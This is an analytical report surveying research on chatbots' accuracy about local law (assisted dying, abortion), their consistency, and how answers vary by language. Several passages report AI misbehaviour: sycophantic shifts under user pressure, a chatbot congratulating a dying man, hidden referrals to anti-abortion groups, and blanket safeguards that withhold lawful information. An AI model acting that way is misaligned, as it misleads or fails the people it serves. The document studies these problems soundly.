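Accuracy matters most if AI systems should follow local law, because a system that misstates a statute cannot reliably obey it. But the family in London needs a correct account of the English offence whether or not the developer thinks AI systems should follow local law.

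### What chatbots tell people about abortion

Journalists have tested chatbots on abortion, where the law also varies from place to place. In Germany, a woman who wants an abortion generally has to attend a counselling session, obtain a certificate and then wait three days. *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (Chernobylskaya, 2026), an investigation for the German news site netzpolitik.org, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude between February and April 2026. The journalists invented three women: a 16-year-old, a 28-year-old in a probationary period at work, and a 36-year-old mother of two. Posing as each woman, they asked each chatbot seven questions in German, English and Italian, which produced 36 conversations.

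The first answers were mostly correct, and the German ones often mentioned the counselling and the waiting period. But in 11 of the 12 German conversations, the chatbot listed the Catholic charity Caritas alongside centres that issue the certificate. Caritas stopped issuing it in 2002 at the Pope's demand. In six conversations, the chatbot called Caritas a "recognised" counselling centre. A woman who followed this advice could complete the counselling without getting the certificate and have to start again elsewhere.

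A chatbot can describe a legal procedure correctly and still send someone to an office that won't carry it out. The same could happen with assisted dying in France, where some private institutions may refuse to allow the procedure on their premises.

*Chatbots incitan a las mujeres a consultar fuentes de desinformación* (Dotto, 2026), an article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, describes what appears to be the same investigation, with three invented women in Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom, so the two articles are best treated as one piece of evidence. The newsletter post *Our Anti-Abortion, AI Dystopia* quotes the main finding of the original report by openDemocracy, a British news site, that all four chatbots gave the women information from at least one organisation that campaigns against abortion. *KI-Chatbots* (2026), a blog post by the German IT company ctsd, cites the research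 group AlgorithmWatch, which found that 17% of 270 answers recommended Profemina, an organisation that aims to dissuade women from abortion, and that none disclosed this aim.

These findings mainly concern which organisations the chatbots recommend, and they give no error rate for statements of law. The same is true of an American audit in which the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability (2025) asked five AI services about abortion pills. According to The Gander's *AI chatbots are spreading abortion misinformation to Michiganders* (2025), 70% of the answers suggested the hotline of an anti-abortion organisation. People who call it could get bad medical advice, but the answers might still have described Michigan's law correctly.

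Campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate have complained about chatbots' answers. The Catholic news site InfoVaticana's *68 eurodiputados cuestionan que los chatbots remitan a webs provida* (2026) reports that 68 members of the European Parliament questioned the European Commission about chatbots that recommend anti-abortion resources, and that the legal group ADF International called this censorship. On the anti-abortion side, Students for Life objects in *ChatGPT is aiding abortion vendors* (2026) that ChatGPT explains how to get an abortion even to users in states that prohibit it. Neither complaint is evidence of a legal error, because a chatbot could recommend anti-abortion resources or explain how to get an abortion and still state the law accurately.

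People in countries with strict abortion laws use chatbots to look for abortion care. Women on Web's *Artificial intelligence pathways to abortion care* reports that the organization's website, where people can request abortion pills, received 431 clicks from ChatGPT in 2024 and 8,623 in 2025. More than half of the clicks came from ten countries, most of them with highly restrictive laws, and the Philippines, Peru and Brazil were among the top five. A mistake about the law could be especially harmful to these users.

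### Error rates in different places

Legal scholars have measured errors more directly. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) found that public chatbots often hallucinated, meaning that their answers did not match the law in force. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) reports that GPT-4 did best in tests of the same generation of models, and that the models did poorly on localised legal knowledge, such as cases from the lowest federal courts. Those models are long obsolete, but later researchers have found a similar pattern.

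In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) tested AI models on the same legal problems in three cities. They took 100 real requests for advice from a Reddit forum, on housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic, and removed any sign of where the writer lived. They then told models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that the problem arose in Los Angeles, London or Sydney, and asked for an answer, the exact provision that supported it, and a summary of that provision. Two lawyers looked up each provision and compared it with the summary.

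| City | Summaries with any error | Summaries with a major error | Different laws cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% | 37 |
| London | 55% | 37% | 78 |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% | 62 |

A minor error could be a reference to the wrong subsection, as when a model correctly gave 21 days as the deadline for a Californian landlord to return a deposit but cited the paragraph before the right one. A major error could mislead anyone who relied on the citation. For example, a model was asked what happens in Sydney if a defendant flees before the last court date, and it cited a section on offenders whose parole has been revoked.

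The lawyers graded the summaries, not the advice, so the table does not show that 45% of users in Los Angeles would have received wrong advice. A model can give the right answer but cite the wrong section. The models also date from late 2024, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. The differences between cities are more informative than the rates.

Curran and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on more text about the law of larger jurisdictions. Their Australian results support this. Models made an error 39% of the time when they cited the Fair Work Act, which covers the whole country, and all 32 times they cited the Residential Tenancies Act of New South Wales, a state of about eight million people.

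Population can't be the whole explanation, because England has more people than California, yet the models did worse on London. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London, since California gathers much of its law into a few large codes while English law is spread over many acts. One much-discussed family code may be easier for a model to learn than several separate statutes. The scenarios also came from a largely American forum, so they may have suited American law better even after editing.

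*CIVI* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test of more recent models that could search the web. It used 4,097 multiple-choice questions built from 576 government web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, on subjects such as health services and benefits. Each question had eight options, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no others. Average accuracy was 65.6% on federal questions, 62.6% on state or provincial ones and 56.7% on local ones. The best of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 78.3%. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7% on a sample of 150 questions.

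Accuracy varied more by level of government than by country. It averaged 63.4% for the United States, 62.0% for Australia and 59.1% for Canada, a range of 4.3 percentage points, while the gap between federal and local questions was 8.9 points. Errors are therefore more common for smaller and less documented jurisdictions, at least within these countries. This matters for assisted dying because Australian and American states make their own laws on it, so a correct answer to a patient's question requires knowledge of state law.

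All these tests used English-language law from rich countries. Models might well make more errors on Hungarian or Estonian law, because they have less text to learn from. Curran and colleagues cite indirect support from Moayeri and colleagues, who found that models recalled basic facts such as population less accurately for countries in sub-Saharan Africa than for those in North America.

### Whether systems ask where the user is

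The questions in these studies included the jurisdiction, but the family writing about their father didn't give one. Whether the system gets the law right in that case depends on which country it assumes, or on whether it asks the family.

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (Wang and Suresh, 2026) tested seven American and Chinese models on 60 short prompts that named no country, such as "Legal protections against discrimination". Each model received every prompt in English and in Chinese, under three sets of instructions. An annotator then labelled each of the 2,520 answers with the country whose rules it described.

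Without added instructions, the American models gave US rules in 29% of their answers to English prompts, compared several countries in 35%, and stayed general in another 35%. In Chinese, the same models described China's rules 43% of the time and US rules less than 1% of the time. When Wang and Suresh told all seven models to give a single answer, 74.5% of the answers in English relied on US rules and 53.3% of those in Chinese relied on China's. The prompt's language shifted the answers in the same direction for every model.

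An English-speaking family in London could therefore get an answer based on American law, while a Chinese-speaking family on the same street gets one based on Chinese law. Wang and Suresh mention a similar report from Canada, where accountants had to correct AI-generated tax advice that applied US rules to Canadian taxpayers. Developers' instructions to be brief and decisive may make such errors more likely, because they discourage comparisons between countries.

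The study doesn't show how often models ask where the user is, because it did not count clarifying questions separately. Its prompts were also bare phrases, whereas a real message about a father's illness may contain clues such as the name of a hospital, and a chatbot app may have the user's approximate location. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the location when the answer depends on it, or at least state which country's rules it is describing.

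### What looking up the current law changes

A search tool can correct a model whose training ended before the latest vote, but the benefit depends on how the model uses it. In tests by Liu and colleagues, models that could search repeatedly scored 10 percentage points higher than the same models without search, while looking up documents only once raised accuracy by less than one point.

Liu and colleagues then gave the model the correct government page for each question it had got wrong and asked again. If the model now got it right, they checked what had happened the first time. In 34.5% of failures, the model had not searched, and in 37.6% it had searched without finding the right page. In most of the other failures, the model had found the page but still answered wrongly. Depending on the model, only 2.3% to 4.8% of failures persisted when it was given the page.

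Models differed greatly in how often they searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched on 13.5% of questions and DeepSeek V3.2 on nearly all of them. GPT-5.4 searched on 40% of federal questions and 93% of local ones, and was slightly more accurate on the local ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 also searched almost every time, yet it was 22.5 points less accurate on local questions than on federal ones.

Curran and colleagues cite a study by Magesh and colleagues in which even legal research tools that retrieve documents hallucinated. Liu and colleagues describe how New York City's official MyCity chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could legally fire employees who reported harassment.

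Their test included only questions that a single page could answer, but questions about assisted dying can require more than one. A model that finds the French statute but doesn't notice that the government's decrees are missing may tell a patient in Lyon that a doctor can now help. For England, a model that finds reports of the 2025 vote would also need to find the later report of the bill's defeat.

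### What is known about assisted dying

None of these studies reports a separate error rate for assisted dying, so they can only suggest what to expect. The rules are often state law, have several conditions, and change, all of which make errors more likely. But newspapers cover the subject heavily, and a model's training data may include far more text about the Dutch euthanasia law than about tenancies in New South Wales.

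One publicised case concerns tone more than law. At an Australian parliamentary inquiry in September 2026, Andrew Hastie MP described an email from a terminally ill constituent in Western Australia who had told a chatbot that he was considering voluntary assisted dying, which is legal there. According to The Queenslander's *‘Congratulations!’ AI tells user mulling assisted death* (2026), the replies included "Congratulations!" and "that is wonderful news!" Chernobylskaya tells a similar story about a 26-year-old German woman whom ChatGPT congratulated on a pregnancy she did not want. Hastie's account is a single second-hand anecdote and doesn't show how often this happens or whether the chatbot went on to explain the state's rules correctly.

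An AI system could also make the opposite mistake and treat a lawful request as a suicidal crisis. Developers build safeguards that recognise signs of self-harm and respond with a crisis line, but "I want to end my life" could come from someone in crisis or from a patient asking about a lawful procedure. Suppose 1,000 people send such a message, of whom 900 are in crisis and 100 are patients. A safeguard that gives everyone only the crisis line would respond appropriately to 90% of them but fail all 100 patients.

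The two groups also overlap in countries such as the Netherlands, where a patient can qualify because of psychiatric suffering. A safeguard that ignores the user's location can't account for this, though even there a chatbot has good reason to make sure that a person in distress knows where to get immediate help.

Reports about Meta's chatbots show how a blanket rule could withhold lawful information about abortion. KFF Health News' *Sex, Abortion Are Taboo Topics For Meta Chatbots, Leaked Papers Show* summarises leaked documents, first reported by *Mother Jones*, that bar the chatbots from giving minors information that helps them obtain an abortion. Meta disputes the claims. If the report is right, the rule would apply even where minors can lawfully have an abortion. The rule concerns abortion and age, so it does not show how safeguards treat dying patients.

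### A test that would settle the matter

A proper test would start with short descriptions of patients, written with lawyers in each jurisdiction. Each description would match another except for one fact that affects eligibility for assisted dying, such as life expectancy, residence or whether the suffering is psychiatric. For example, a woman with eight months to live does not qualify in Oregon, but would if doctors expected her to die within six. The test should cover small jurisdictions, places where few people write in English, and places where the law has just changed. It would need about 200 questions per jurisdiction to distinguish reliably between error rates of 10% and 20%.

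Researchers would ask each question with and without naming the place, and with and without a search tool. When the place was missing, they would record whether the system asked for it. They would count answers that wrongly call an act legal separately from answers that wrongly call it illegal, because the two errors can cause different harms. Telling a relative in London that helping someone die is lawful could lead to a prosecution, while telling a patient in Amsterdam that euthanasia is illegal could deprive him of a choice he has.

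Local experts should grade AI systems' answers about local law. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *Evaluating free AI chatbots on civic and human rights topics* used expert assessments of free-text answers across 15 countries, so this is feasible. Using a language model instead would be cheaper but riskier. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about Korean statutes, an automated judge agreed with human assessors 88.3% of the time, but it often passed generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the ministry responsible.

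A separate part of the test should cover the safeguards, using pairs of similarly worded messages, one from an eligible patient and one from a person in crisis. Researchers would report how many patients received correct information and, separately, how many people in crisis received help.

If models answered correctly whenever the question named the jurisdiction, developers could prevent most errors by having the system ask for it. If models still misapplied the statute's conditions when given its current text, an agent could not be trusted to follow local law on assisted dying. Even a chatbot that only explains the law should then refer the family to a local lawyer or doctor.

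## Whether the same question gets the same answer when repeated or reworded

A family can check a chatbot's account of the English law on helping someone to die against the statute, but they have no equivalent text for checking its answer on whether helping would be wrong. That answer should at least not depend on chance. If a son asks whether it would be wrong to help his father die and gets the answer yes, and his sister asks in slightly different words and gets the answer no, neither can treat the reply as the system's view.

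All five views of how a system should answer require some consistency. For example, a system isn't neutral if it sets out both sides for the son but gives his sister a verdict, and it isn't following the law of the place if it applies English law to him and Dutch law to her.

### How researchers measure consistency

Researchers test consistency in five main ways:

- repeating an identical question many times;
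- rewording it without changing its meaning;
- asking related questions on one topic, such as whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal;
- changing the answer format, for example from multiple choice to a short essay;
- adding pressure, such as a counterargument or a remark that everyone agrees with the user.

The same question can get different answers because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0, the software always takes the most probable token, which should produce the same answer every time. But tiny rounding differences between computers can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally probable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured how often two OpenAI models' verdicts flipped when they graded other models'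 answers. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

Counting reversed verdicts is simple but crude. A model that gives "permitted" a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another has reversed its most probable answer while hardly changing. Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the size of the change into account. It averages the two sets of probabilities, measures how far each set is from that average, and takes the mean of the two results:

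JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) × log₂(P(y) / M(y))

Suppose a model gives "permitted" a probability of 80% under one wording and 20% under another. The average is 50%. The first wording's distance from the average is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5), or about 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28. The second wording is the same distance from the average, so the divergence is also 0.28. Identical probabilities score 0, a change from 51% to 49% scores about 0.0003, and a change from 100% to 0% scores 1.

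### Clear dilemmas and contested ones

In an early large test, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) gave 28 models 687 clear dilemmas, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones. They put each dilemma in six forms, combining three question styles with two orders of the options, and asked each form five or ten times. One score measured how undecided a model was when the form stayed the same, and another measured how much its answers changed when the form changed. A model that chooses "assist" half the time in every form is therefore consistent, even though it is undecided. If a model always refuses when the options are labelled A and B but always assists when asked to compare them, it is inconsistent across forms despite being decided within each one.

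Most of the models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were undecided in the ambiguous ones. Seven, however, favoured one action roughly 80% of the time on average, even in ambiguous cases. In one such case, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 each favoured refusing at least 75% of the time. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this agreement between different companies' models. All these models are now obsolete, but the distinction between being undecided and being inconsistent is still useful.

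*Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) added a comparison with people. The researchers used GPT-4 to generate more than 8,000 questions, including rewordings and translations, on over 300 topics, and checked the English versions by hand. They tested several models, including Meta's Llama 3 and GPT-4o, across rewordings, related questions, answer formats and languages. On the American topics, 81 people answered reworded questions and another 84 answered related ones.

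The table shows how inconsistent the models' answers were across related questions on American topics. The scores are a variant of Jensen–Shannon divergence, in which a complete reversal scores about 0.46. "Base" means the model before developers trained it to answer questions.

| | Average | Euthanasia | Women's rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, chat version | 0.19 | about 0.4 | 0 |
| Llama 3, base version | 0.12 | about 0.2 | about 0.1 |
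| Human participants | 0.29 | – | – |

The large models were about as consistent as the people, or more consistent, on both related questions and rewordings. They were less consistent on controversial topics than on uncontroversial ones such as national parks, and euthanasia was among the topics where they were least consistent. The measured inconsistency of people is probably too high, because they could answer only yes or no, while the researchers could read a model's exact probabilities. A slight shift therefore counted as a slight change for a model but could count as a full reversal for a person.

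Some of the apparent inconsistency on euthanasia may be a reasonable mixed view. Two of the five questions ask whether legal euthanasia could be misused and whether it could lead to involuntary euthanasia. Moore and colleagues count "yes" to either question as opposition, but a Dutch doctor could answer "yes" to both and still support the Dutch law, because its safeguards exist to prevent these outcomes.

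### When the answer format changes

Two other groups of researchers reached a much less favourable conclusion. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) used a popular online quiz with 62 political propositions and four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier studies that had given this quiz to language models, ten of which had pressed the models to choose.

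When they were not instructed to choose, four of the ten models tested never gave a usable answer, and a fifth gave only one. Röttger and colleagues read 100 of the unusable answers. Of these, 63 gave arguments for both sides, 22 gave arguments for one side, and only six were outright refusals. Adding an instruction to choose, sometimes with a plea that the user would otherwise lose their job, made most of the models give usable answers more often. Many published verdicts therefore came from models that would not have given one without such an instruction.

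The forced answers also changed with small changes in wording. Across ten near-identical wordings, a small model from the French company Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view". When asked for an opinion piece or a blog post instead of a choice, both models switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on about a third of the propositions, and neither ever switched the other way.

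Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the shifts caused by changing a question's format with differences between countries. They gave five models 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, countries typically differed by 0.114 (one standard deviation), and these trivial changes often moved a model's answers further than that. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of option order for evidence that a model holds Japanese rather than Brazilian values.

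### How both findings can hold

The findings conflict partly because the studies tested different models. The favourable result of Moore and colleagues applies to large models, whereas Röttger and colleagues tested rewording on one small model and GPT-3.5. The studies also used different standards of comparison. People contradict themselves fairly often, so a model can be as consistent as a person and still be unreliable. On many questions, average opinion differs so little between countries that a modest shift in a model's answers exceeds the difference. Moore and colleagues also shuffled the options, which tends to cancel out any preference for the first one listed, while Khan and colleagues reversed the order to expose that preference.

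The kind of change matters even more. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) compared several kinds, using 2,939 personal dilemmas from the Reddit forum that supplied some of the scenarios in the ETHICS dataset. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to assign blame to the writer, the other party, both or neither, or say that they lacked information. The last three rows of the table come from a sample of 100 dilemmas.

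| Change to the question | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| A sentence removed, or a trivial detail changed or added | 7.5% |
| Story retold in a different voice | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved from the user's message to the operator's | 22.5% |
| No instructions or list of verdicts | 55.0% |

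Small edits changed verdicts no more often than repeating the question did, which fits the favourable findings. Changing the narrator's voice or the format of the task had far more effect, which fits the unfavourable ones. The last figure is somewhat inflated, because software had to sort free-form advice into the five categories, and two people who tried the same task agreed on only 66% of answers. But part of the change is plainly real, since models blamed the writer in 38.2% of cases when they had to give a verdict first and in 9.2% when not asked for one.

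A researcher who asks a model to choose between "permitted" and "forbidden" may get the same answer to every rewording and still learn little about the advice the family would receive, because the family's message about their father doesn't include a list of answers to choose from.

### Hard legal questions asked twenty times

Judges are supposed to decide like cases alike, so lawyers have particular reason to worry about answers that change by chance. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme chose 500 decisions of US federal appeals courts in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, with changed names and the best argument for each side. They then asked each of three models 20 times per case, at a temperature of 0, which party should win. They called a model unstable on a question if any of its 20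 answers differed from the rest.

Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. A legal expert compared contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. In one case about commercial speech, some answers concluded that a restriction was broader than necessary and others that it was not.

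These cases had divided experienced judges, so the rates for routine questions should be lower. The strict definition also raises the rates. If a model gives its less usual answer 5% of the time, asking 20 times has a 64% chance of exposing the disagreement, compared with 14% for asking three times. GPT-4o and Gemini each had many questions on which nearly all 20 answers agreed. But a litigant or patient usually asks only once, and cannot tell from one answer whether asking again would produce the same one.

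*LLMs on Trial* (2025) tested 15 models on judging legal cases and found an average inconsistency of over 15% at temperature 0, and more at temperature 1.

Newer models appear more consistent, at least on moral questions. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) put 100 scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, three times each. Depending on the model and its settings, the verdict varied across repeats for zero to seven scenarios. Each model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of ten reworded pairs. These figures do not replace the legal ones, since three repeats miss much of the variation that 20 would reveal. Many of the scenarios were also classic puzzles such as the trolley problem, so the models may have learned the standard answers from philosophy textbooks.

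Related questions may be a harder test of consistency than rewordings. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) had GPT, Mistral and Llama models judge sets of slightly different scenarios from a single ethical standpoint, and found that the models contradicted their own earlier judgements.

### Whether reasoning models are steadier

Reasoning models work through a problem in intermediate text before they answer. This might make their answers more consistent, because the model has to consider both sides each time, or less consistent, because there are more points at which chance can change the outcome.

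The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes answers more consistent. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked o1 about 50 of their legal questions and found it unstable on 14, or 28%. That is better than GPT-4o and worse than Claude 3.5, although o1 was at a disadvantage because it ran at a fixed temperature of 1. In Madur's test, switching reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts. It did not improve agreement between reworded pairs, which was already close to perfect, but it did help when the scenarios differed only in details such as a person's nationality or race. DeepSeek-V3.1's verdicts varied in three of ten such sets without reasoning and in one of ten with it. The average amount of reasoning ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, so Claude's verdicts may have changed little only because it reasoned very little.

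Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four older reasoning models and found that they changed 19.4% of their verdicts overall, close to the rates at which ordinary models changed theirs when the format changed. The verdicts were least stable on the dilemmas where the models' reasoning contained the most rechecking. Different models tended to recheck the same dilemmas, presumably the hardest ones, so the rechecking may not have caused the instability. On present evidence, a developer cannot assume that switching on reasoning will make a model's verdict on assisted dying more stable.

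### Arguing with the system

Even a short remark from the user can affect the answer. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added single sentences to the dilemmas. Models blamed the writer 4.3 percentage points more often when the writer mentioned that most people thought they had overreacted, and 1.9 points more often when the writer insisted on having done nothing wrong. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which models, shown opposing accounts of a conflict, affirmed both sides in nearly half of the cases. A father who wants to die and a daughter who opposes it might therefore each conclude that the chatbot agreed with them.

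A model that gives the same answer when a question is reworded may still change it under pressure from the user. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) counts a verdict as consistent if it stays the same when the options are reordered, and separately examines whether it holds up against premises the user supplies. The paper reports that training models to argue about moral questions and reward their own arguments made them more decisive but also easier to sway.

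Changing a verdict is sometimes right. If the daughter adds that her father first asked to die during an untreated depression, a sensible adviser would reconsider, but nothing relevant has changed if she only repeats that she is upset. A test of how models respond to pressure has to separate new reasons from insistence. This is harder in law, where sympathy for a party may or may not be relevant. *Judge AI* (2026), which extended an experiment on models acting as judges to newer models and reasoning models, found that the effect of sympathy varied among them.

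### Stable values, stable hedging and stable refusals

A chatbot can be consistent without giving a verdict. Asked 20 times whether it would be wrong to help the father die, one chatbot might set out both sides every time, and another might decline every time to discuss it. Both would be as consistent as a chatbot that always answered that it would be wrong.

Researchers can easily misread a model's answer if they overlook whether it was allowed to decline. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries. When "no preference" was an option, it chose that every time. When they removed the option, it favoured some countries over others. The first result shows a stable habit of declining to rank people, and the second shows how the model answers when it can't decline. Neither is obviously the model's "real" value. The first result better predicts the behaviour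 of a chatbot that will always be free to decline, while the second matters more if software will make the model choose between patients.

Scoring rules can also hide the difference. Scherrer and colleagues recorded a 50–50 split when a model gave no usable answer to a dilemma in a given question style, so a consistent refusal looked the same as complete indecision. A model that gave each answer a probability of 50% every time would score as perfectly consistent on Jensen–Shannon divergence.

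A model can also score high on consistency by repeating the same wording. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) simulated groups of ten agents talking under growing social pressure. Llama 3.3 scored high on consistency largely because it repeated stock phrases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined consistency with signs of weighing alternatives. Fukui detected those signs by counting keywords, so this evidence is only suggestive.

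Changing a fact that should matter is a better way to tell a stable value from a stock refusal. If the father has not asked to die, a system that consistently values autonomy should change its verdict from "permitted" to "forbidden", while a stock refusal would stay the same.

How desirable each kind of stability is depends on one's views. Hedging consistently on the moral question follows OpenAI's guidance on euthanasia and would satisfy anyone who wants AI to take no side. But the same hedging would be a failure if the family asked what English law says.

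### What would settle the matter

To settle whether answers stay the same, researchers would have to put contested questions to current models the way users do, for example in a message about a father's illness, with no list of options. They would need to ask each question about 60 times to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that a model gives 5% of the time. They would also need rewordings by people from several jurisdictions, and versions that demand a choice, to measure how much that demand changes the answers.

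Researchers should record verdicts, balanced accounts and refusals separately. They should also note whether the system agreed to write the letter to the clinic, since it could give the same moral answer each time but help only sometimes. Human participants should answer the same questions in the same formats, some of them more than once. For the part on pressure, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) offers a useful design, giving every model judge the same randomly generated prompts. Only half of the added arguments should contain a relevant new fact.

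If a model's verdict stayed the same after rewording, a change of format and objections that gave no reasons, but changed when the father had not asked to die, it would be fair to say the model had a stable value. If the verdict was steady only when researchers forced a choice, published scores would be a poor guide to the answers families read. If it varied between identical requests, even someone who knew the model well could not reliably predict a single answer.

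## Whether answers change with language, and whether they match each country's views

If the son in the London family asks the chatbot in English whether it would be wrong to help his father die, and his grandmother asks in Polish, they are asking about the same man under the same law. Translating the question changes more than rewording it does, because the model then draws on different training text, much of it from Poland, which has its own law and prevailing opinion. Some people would therefore welcome a different answer in Polish. A different answer would be easier to defend if answers varied between languages as opinion varies between countries, but researchers who have looked for such a match have mostly not found one.

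### Limits on rights in eight languages

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to judge governments that restrict people's rights. GPT-4.1 wrote the 144 scenarios, which cover 24 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Each right has a minor and a severe restriction in each of three settings: ordinary times, civil unrest and the aftermath of a natural disaster. In one minor restriction, everyone who finishes their education must do three months of community work. In a severe one, people displaced by a hurricane must wear wristbands that track their movements around a government shelter.

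Google Translate put the scenarios into Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Romanian, Russian, Spanish and Zulu. The models wrote a paragraph on whether the government's action was acceptable, and GPT-4.1 graded the paragraph from 1 (strongly reject) to 5 (strongly endorse).

Models accepted restrictions least readily in English and Spanish and most readily in Chinese and Hindi. GPT-3.5's scores varied most, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi. A second set of scenarios, based on the European Convention on Human Rights and run in four languages, showed a similar pattern. The table gives average scores for some models.

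| Model | English | Romanian | Russian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.07 | 2.20 | 2.24 | 2.55 |
| GPT-4o | 2.82 | 2.87 | 3.07 | 3.18 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.35 | 3.43 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.35 | 3.49 | 4.32 |
| Average of all eleven | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.07 | 3.39 |

GPT-3.5 inflates the average gap between English and Chinese, but without it the gap is still about 0.45 points. The choice of model matters at least as much as the language. Claude Sonnet 4 in Chinese was less accepting of restrictions than nine of the other ten models were in English.

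The operator's instructions had a much larger effect than language. Samway and colleagues told models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. In English, the two instructions produced scores that differed by an average of 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, scoring only about 2.4 even when told to defend government authority. It resisted that instruction less in Romanian and Chinese than in English.

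Models also accepted severe restrictions on rights more readily after a natural disaster than during civil unrest. They accepted restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education, more readily than restrictions on political and civil rights.

Answer format again made a difference. When models answered with a number, none differed significantly from the human raters. When they wrote a paragraph, nine of the eleven differed significantly, most of them by endorsing restrictions more often. But the human raters were four computer science students who rated 20 scenarios in English and gave the same score only 21% of the time, so their ratings are a poor guide to what any wider population thinks.

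The translations are a more serious weakness. In one of the published examples, a hurricane leaves much of the country "without power", and the Chinese version uses a word that means political authority, not electricity. When the scenarios were translated back into English as a check, most had kept their meaning, though the Zulu versions were the least reliable. Grading was also rough, since two people who scored the same 100 answers agreed exactly on 56 of them. Random grading errors largely cancel out over many answers, but a scenario that reads differently in Chinese would shift every model's score in the same direction.

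All these models are at least a year old, and the scenarios left out the right to life, the article most relevant to assisted dying. Samway and colleagues also didn't ask people in China or India the same questions, so their results don't show whether the higher scores in Chinese and Hindi are closer to or further from opinion there.

### Where a neutral article falls between two sides

In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) compared each model with itself rather than with an outside standard. They tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, including immigration, religion and healthcare. For each combination of language and topic, each model wrote ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten that were meant to be neutral. The researchers converted every passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then trained a simple classifier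 to distinguish the passages for the position from those against it, and used it to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). The "neutral point" is the average position of the neutral passages on this scale.

If a model's neutral articles on immigration score 0.3 in French and −0.3 in English, the French articles read more like the model's own French arguments for immigration, and the English articles read more like its English arguments against it. Each article is compared only with text in the same language, which makes this a fairer way to compare languages than scoring the articles on an American political quiz.

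Differences between prompts on the same topic, in the same language and to the same model, accounted for 88% of the variation. Of the remaining 12%, language and its interaction with topic explained 62%, topic alone 26%, and everything to do with the choice of model 12%. Language therefore explained about five times as much as the model, but only about 7% of all the variation. Comparing one article in French with one in English would therefore show very little about the effect of either language.

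This seems to conflict with the results on human rights, where models differed from one another at least as much as languages did, because the two studies measured different things. Scoring each model against its own arguments removes much of the general difference between permissive and strict models, whereas the 1-to-5 scale records that difference.

No language leaned the same way on every topic. On democracy, Arabic passages were furthest towards the case for and Japanese passages were furthest towards the case against. On regulating AI, Japanese passages were furthest towards the case for, and Arabic passages leaned that way slightly less than average. A developer therefore could not correct the differences by making the same adjustment to a language on every topic.

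The models also resembled one another. The average pattern of ten models correlated with the eleventh's at 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match, so switching to another company's model would not remove the effect. The resemblance might come from similar training data, or from the prompts, since all the models received the same translations from English by Claude Opus 4.7.

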